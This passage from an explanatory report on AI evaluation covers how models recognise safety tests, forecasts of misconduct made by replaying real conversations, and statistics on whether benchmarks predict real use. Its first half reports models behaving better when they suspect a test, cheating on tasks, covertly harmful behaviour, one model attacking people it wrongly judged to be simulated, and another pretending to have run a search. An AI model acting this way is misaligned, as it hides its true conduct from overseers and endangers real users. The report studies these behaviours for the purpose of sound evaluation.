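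Anthropic's audits of the model used a stricter measure. An investigator examined signals inside the model, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts met this standard. Other evaluators count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

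| Model | What counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that test awareness shaped a choice | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 32 |
| GPT-5.5, one version | Mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 16 |

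The rows come from different scenarios, so only those with the same measure and the same tester are comparable. Even then, a fall from 43% to 16% could mean that the newer model recognised fewer tests or that it wrote about them less. The second possibility is becoming more plausible. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong maths competitor about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from about 6 minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. A model that can solve such problems without written working could also recognise a test without writing that down.

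### Considering a test and acting on it

The 96% figure alone doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved differently when it suspected a test. A model might suspect a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and behave well in those 96 but not in the other four. Suspicion may have made no difference, and the other four scenarios may just have been harder. Or the model may behave well only when it suspects a test, in which case it would do badly with real users. Four cases without suspicion are too few to tell which explanation is right. The more often a model recognises tests, the less evaluators can learn by comparing its behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

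The 43% figure comes closer, because it includes only cases where the awareness was linked to a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For instance, a model might mention its suspicion to the user and otherwise behave the same.

To measure the effect, evaluators have to change what the model believes and keep everything else fixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added one line at the top identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. The 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 is large for one added sentence, but peralice stresses that the result is tentative. It comes from a single task, and the line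 was chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier work.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports an effect in the same direction from Apollo Research's work. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. If that held everywhere, evaluators could treat every conduct score as too favourable and correct for it.

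Models don't always behave the same way in invented scenarios as in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests are long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

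Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but stating the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A model told that the test measures whether it finishes the job might, for example, ignore a warning that it would act on in real use. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured.

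Evaluators should also not simply believe a model that explains its conduct by saying the situation wasn't real. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

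That seems right for deciding whether a problem exists, but it doesn't justify using the share of bad transcripts to predict real-world behavior, since Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in tests than in use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the company can see how accurate its forecast was.

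The sample comes only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It leaves out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A program first removes names and other identifying details. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across these releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

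The method also correctly predicted whether misconduct would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of real prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

However, a much simpler forecast, that each rate stays the same as for the previous model, did surprisingly well. Before the study, Williams and colleagues had predicted that replaying conversations would be more accurate. For GPT-5.4, replaying was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed a lot and in 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so a developer can't use replaying only where it works best.

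The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

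Good forecasts also don't prove that the grader is right. The same grader produces both the forecast and the "real" rate, so both will leave out any kind of deception it misses.

### How often models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues gave conversations and test transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. They also searched the model's original reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing it. The figures are percentages.

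| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scenarios testing for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-bench | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |

The first two rows match partly because a replay is a real conversation except for the last reply. Evaluators still want this match, since it means the model has almost no sign that it is being tested.

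The bug reports in SWE-bench are real, yet GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench transcript as a test. The copies' reasoning suggests that they relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Using natural material therefore doesn't help much if the evaluator presents it in an exam format. The measures also differ widely here, since the model never mentioned an alignment test while working on these tasks.

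### Making invented scenarios more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added realism measures intended to make its invented scenarios harder for models to recognise, along with 70 new scenarios. These changes have not kept recognition down in Anthropic's newest models. In Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in a larger share of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 than for the three earlier models it was compared with, though the share might have been even higher without the changes.

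Bloom discards the worst cases. From 150 short conversations with Sonnet 4.5, Gupta and colleagues removed those that the judge scored 7 or higher for being unrealistic, invalid or recognised as a test. The measured bias then rose slightly, which suggests that these conversations had made the model look a little better than it was. But discarding works only when the model seldom recognises the test. At a recognition rate of 96%, only 4 in every 100 transcripts would remain, and they would probably not be typical.

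More hopefully, the researcher Ivanov reports making scheming tests that are indistinguishable from real use. Ivanov also argues that it isn't much of a problem if a model suspects a test everywhere, including with real customers, because what matters is whether it can tell tests from real use. By that standard, the 96% figure needs to be compared with the same model's rate in ordinary use.

The clearest measurement of a gain in realism comes from OpenAI's work on coding agents. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of employees' work with coding agents. A second program, also based on GPT-5.4, compared each simulated run with the real one and tried to pick the real one. At first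 it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected by chance.

The prompts of both programs had been tuned over eight rounds, but a stronger model might still notice differences. The improvements also all involve adding more real material, which the author of a wholly invented scenario doesn't have.

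### Privacy, rare events and repeatability

Replays can't replace invented scenarios for testing rare events. OpenAI estimates that its method can't measure misconduct that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

The two methods estimate different things:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it.

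A replay estimates how often a model misbehaves in use, which depends on how often a situation arises and how often the model misbehaves in it. Bloom estimates something like the second rate, under pressure from a persistent simulated user. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of invented scenarios of some kind, and such situations arise once in a million conversations. The rate in use would be 3 in 10 million, far too low for a replay to find, but a developer would still want to know if the misconduct could kill someone. Estimating how many users will be affected, however, also requires knowing how often the situation arises.

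Privacy limits who can run replays, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get real conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This gives an outside auditor some help, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

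Researchers can publish a Bloom test's settings file so that anyone can rerun the test. Bloom calls this file a seed, but unlike a template generator's seed, it produces new scenarios each time, and the simulated user reacts differently to each target. Researchers who need identical items can fix the prompts of single-question tests, but fixed prompts leak into training data more easily. Replays of private conversations are harder for others to check, and the conversations change over time. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misconduct varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next.

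A developer can also base invented tests on misconduct that has already happened. After incidents with an internal model, OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into adversarial tests and found that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. Few conduct tests are supported by evidence of this kind, but developers can use this approach only after something has gone wrong.

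## Measuring whether a generated test predicts performance in use

Few benchmark makers check whether their scores predict anything outside the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

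Even the 53.4% is generous, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The figures are also approximate, because agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.52) on the 46 papers that two experts reviewed. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and practice may have improved since 2024.

Bean and colleagues found synthetic examples in 47.5% of the benchmarks and warn that a larger test is no better if its items are unrepresentative. Their example is AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A test built from AIME problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, however many problems it included.

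### The procedure

Suppose an online shop has 1,000 generated customer requests and wants to know whether scores on them predict how well a model will serve its customers. It can find out in five steps:

1. Name the outcome that matters. Before seeing any scores, the shop decides what counts as success, for example that the model settles the request correctly and no employee has to correct it within a week.
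2. Sample real cases. The shop draws requests at random from several months of records. If employees pick the ones they remember, they will pick too many disasters.
3. Run the same models on both sets, with the same instructions, tools and scoring. Otherwise a gap between the sets may have other causes, as in the code-review study where F1 fell from 0.847 to 0.066.
4. Compare the order of the models and the level of their scores, which are separate questions.
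5. Compare the kinds of failure. Someone who doesn't know which set a failure came from sorts them all into types. Two sets can both produce 5% failures, one because the model misreads dates and the other because it invents refund rules.

Replaying old requests is still a test, since the original customers can't answer the model's questions. Live use gives better evidence once the models are good enough to be safe. The shop should then assign incoming requests to models at random, because if employees send the hardest requests to the best model, that model may have the highest failure rate.

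If the shop adjusts its generator until the two sets agree, it needs to repeat the comparison with other models, because it has fitted the test to the first ones.

### Illustration 1: a correlation across ten models

Suppose the shop compares ten models and finds a Pearson correlation of 0.8 between their generated-test scores and their success in use. (A Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line.) To find the uncertainty, a statistician converts the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

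z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

Here z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. This corresponds to a correlation between 0.34 and 0.95, so the test could be anything from a weak predictor of performance in use to a nearly perfect one.

| Number of models | 95% interval for a measured correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
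| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

The real uncertainty is usually larger, because the formula treats the models as independent and many come from the same few families.

A high correlation also depends on including weak models. Suppose the shop is choosing from a shortlist whose test scores vary only a third as much as those of all ten models. If the relationship between test and use is otherwise the same, the correlation within the shortlist is only about 0.41.

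### Right order, wrong level

A test can rank models perfectly and still misstate how often they fail. Suppose three models succeed on 98%, 96% and 94% of generated requests, and on 80%, 70% and 60% of real ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, because adding a constant to every score in a set, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the correlation. But the best model fails 20% of the time in use, ten times as often as in the test.

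A generated test can rank models correctly but overestimate their performance in use if its items leave out something that is hard for every model, such as incomplete information. The ranking is enough for a shop that has already decided to use a model and only has to choose one, but the shop needs an accurate estimate of performance to decide whether the model can work without supervision.

### Illustration 2: the mix of requests

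One common cause of a wrong level is a different mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose model A fails on 1% of plain requests and 15% of vague ones. In general,

failure rate = share of plain requests × failure rate on them + share of vague requests × failure rate on them.

If 90% of the test items are plain and 10% are vague, model A fails 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4% of the time. If real customers send equal numbers of each, it fails 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8% of the time. The mix can also change which of two models fails less often, as a second invented model shows.

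| | Plain requests | Vague requests | Test mix (90/10) | Mix in use (50/50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 15% | 2.4% | 8% |
| Model B | 2% | 8% | 2.6% | 5% |

The shop can correct this without running the models again by labeling a random sample of real requests as plain or vague and putting those shares into the formula. The result may still be imprecise. With 100 vague items among 1,000, the estimate of 8% for model A has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. With 500 items of each kind, it is about 1.6 points. A generator should therefore produce many items of the kinds that models often fail, whatever their share in use, and the weighting can come afterwards.

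Reweighting assumes that a generated vague request is as hard as a real one. The sample of real cases is there to check this.

### Illustration 3: no failures in 3,000 items

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 0.999^3000, or about 5%, chance of passing all 3,000 independent generated items. Higher failure rates make a perfect score even less likely, so if a model passes every item, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1%. For other test sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

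A failure rate of 0.1% could still mean 1,000 failures in a million requests. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 items without a failure. The items also have to be independent. If 3,000 items were made up of 50 variants each of 60 templates, with the correlation of 0.5 used for GSM-Symbolic, they would count as about 118 independent items, and the bound would be roughly 2.5%.

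More importantly, the bound holds only for the mix of requests that the generator produces. Suppose 2% of real customers write about two orders in one message, the generator never produces such messages, and the model fails on 20% of them. These failures alone amount to 0.4% of all requests, four times the upper bound. Generating another 100,000 items would tighten the bound for the generator's mix but would not account for these failures.

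### Ranking agents by how well their rank holds up

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that leaderboards for AI agents use predictive validity instead of average scores. Its main evidence comes from an industrial maintenance competition that several of the same researchers helped run. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse the competition in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*.

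Teams in the planning track improved the prompts that break a job into steps, and teams in the execution track improved the code that carries out a fixed plan. Every entry used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B, so the competition compared prompts and code. Teams could try their entries on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other types of equipment.

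| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in both rounds | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.03 | 54.55 |
| Average hidden score | 42.73 | 53.15 |
| Rank correlation between rounds | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

The planning scores roughly preserved the order of the entries but were 11 points too high on average. The execution scores were accurate on average but got the order wrong. Detecting both problems requires comparing both averages and ranks.

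The execution result is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only 11 scenarios. If each scenario is an independent pass-or-fail trial, a score near 55% has a standard error of 15 points. Suppose each entry's true success rate was the same in both rounds, and these rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across entries. The expected correlation between rounds would be only 10² / (10² + 15²), or about 0.3, and with 13 entries the observed correlation could easily be near zero.

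Choosing each team's best public attempt also favours lucky attempts, which probably explains part of the drop in planning. It can't explain all of it, because the organisers chose execution entries the same way and their average hardly fell.

The final ranking was also sensitive to how the organisers combined the scores. They used public scores, hidden scores and a third measure, but left the third on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100. Correcting this would have swapped first and second place. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scaling and weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them, so choosing an outcome in advance has to include deciding how to weight its parts.

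In the competition, then, one rank largely carried over to new scenarios and another may not have. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* adds findings from 14 smaller studies. In one, an agent's success rate fell from 84.1% on scenarios about bearings to 42.7% on scenarios about motors. The paper reports no new experiment, and its authors say they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in use, such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises.

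The rest is a plan. The researchers want to check whether an agent's rank holds up in three situations:

- on scenarios held out at random
- on a type of equipment left out of the ranking, for example hydraulic pumps after ranking the agents on chillers
- on altered requests, with new wording, renamed machines, shifted dates or irrelevant details

They would then give each agent a score:

score = α × average result − β × instability of its rank − γ × spread of its results across scenarios

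The weights α, β and γ have not yet been set. Despite its name, the "predictive-validity score" is an average with penalties. Predictive validity is a correlation across many agents, so it is a property of a test, not of a single agent.

The penalty for spread could also fall on the wrong agents. The researchers measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If each scenario is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this range is 1 for an agent that passes 70% of them and 0 for one that passes 80%. It is also 0 for an agent that passes only 20%, so an agent that fails most scenarios could avoid the penalty.

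To their credit, the researchers specify results that would refute their position. One is a rank correlation of 0.85 or more in at least two of the three situations. Even their firmest result, for the planning track, doesn't rule out a correlation that high, since its interval reaches 0.87. Another condition, that the top tens under the old and new scores have an overlap below 0.85, is too easy to meet, because replacing a single agent gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82.

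All three checks stay within one benchmark. They would show whether a ranking holds when the scenario changes, but the shop would still have to compare the ranking with its own outcomes.

### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

Researchers can also check benchmarks against one another. If two tests both measure mathematics, their scores should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on a history quiz (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two criteria to 56 AI benchmarks.

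One of the researchers behind the review of 445 benchmarks developed a statistical method for this in a master's thesis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, starts from the latent factor model that psychologists use:

test score = sum of (loading × ability) + error specific to the test

A loading is the weight of an ability in a particular test. The method estimates both the loadings and the abilities from a table of scores. With language models, it tends to find one dominant ability that largely reflects size, because bigger models do better on almost everything. Kearns therefore adds an equation in which a model's size influences its abilities, which in turn influence its scores.

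Kearns analyzed scores for 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In the ordinary factor model, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability was a stand-in for model size.

Another result in the thesis casts doubt on that explanation. Kearns also fitted a version that leaves out size but, like the new model, puts the scores on a logistic scale. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split. So the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the information about size.

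Kearns tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating the models' abilities from the other 18, and using those estimates to predict the top fifth of scores on the hidden subtask. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a competing method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement over the competing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it.

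An evaluator could apply this method to a generated test. If a generated arithmetic test loads on the same factor as arithmetic tests written by people, and hardly at all on a factor for general knowledge, that supports its construct validity but doesn't establish its predictive validity. Kearns acknowledges that the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are contrived, and the table contains no results from real-world use.

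### Predicting one benchmark from others

Evaluators may not need to run most benchmarks to know roughly how a model will score. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The 2,604 scores they found filled 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark table. Their program, BenchPress, describes each model mainly by two numbers and uses them to predict the missing scores. The first number reflects the model's general strength, and the second reflects whether it leans towards coding and long documents or towards web search and competition mathematics.

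When the researchers hid half of a model's known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. They also looked for the most informative benchmarks and found that a model's scores on five were enough to predict its scores on the rest with a median error of 3.93 points. The five include MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA.

The 3.93 somewhat understates the error, because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. The same counting rule affects a stricter test on 27 newer models, in which BenchPress learned only from models released earlier. The median error fell from 9.20 points with one known score to 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. But a typical model in the table has 31 scores, so if ten of them count as zero errors, the median over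 all 31 is only the sixth-smallest of the 21 real errors. The 4.6-point error is a better guide because it was measured only on hidden scores.

BenchPress also ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time with closer pairs included.

Predicting scores this way is useful for a developer who wants to skip expensive tests, but much less useful for estimating how often a model fails. If a model's true score is 95.4% and the prediction is 4.6 points too low, the predicted failure rate is twice the real one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also caution that a benchmark isn't unnecessary just because its score can be predicted from other scores, since running it can still reveal where a model fails.

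### Why agreement among benchmarks is not enough

Results on the 133 benchmarks largely agree, and the benchmarks probably do measure something that matters in use to some extent, since a model with more general strength will usually do better at most jobs. But the agreement isn't enough to show this, because benchmarks also share features that customers' requests lack. Most benchmark items state the task completely and have an answer that a program or another model can score. If two generated tests both contain 90% plain requests, both will put model A's failure rate at 2.4%, even for a shop where it fails 8% of the time.

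Developers also increase the agreement between benchmarks by training models for many of them at once. Scores can then rise together without an equal improvement on tasks that no benchmark covers.

Nor do correlations carry over reliably from one link in a chain to the next. Suppose a generated test correlates at 0.8 with a respected benchmark, and the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with success in use. The lowest possible correlation between the generated test and use is

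0.8 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

If a generated test has a correlation of 0.7 with another benchmark, and that benchmark has a correlation of 0.7 with performance in use, the correlation between the generated test and performance in use could still be slightly below zero. It will usually be higher in practice, but only a direct comparison can establish it. HELMET measured only the first of these correlations for needle tests.
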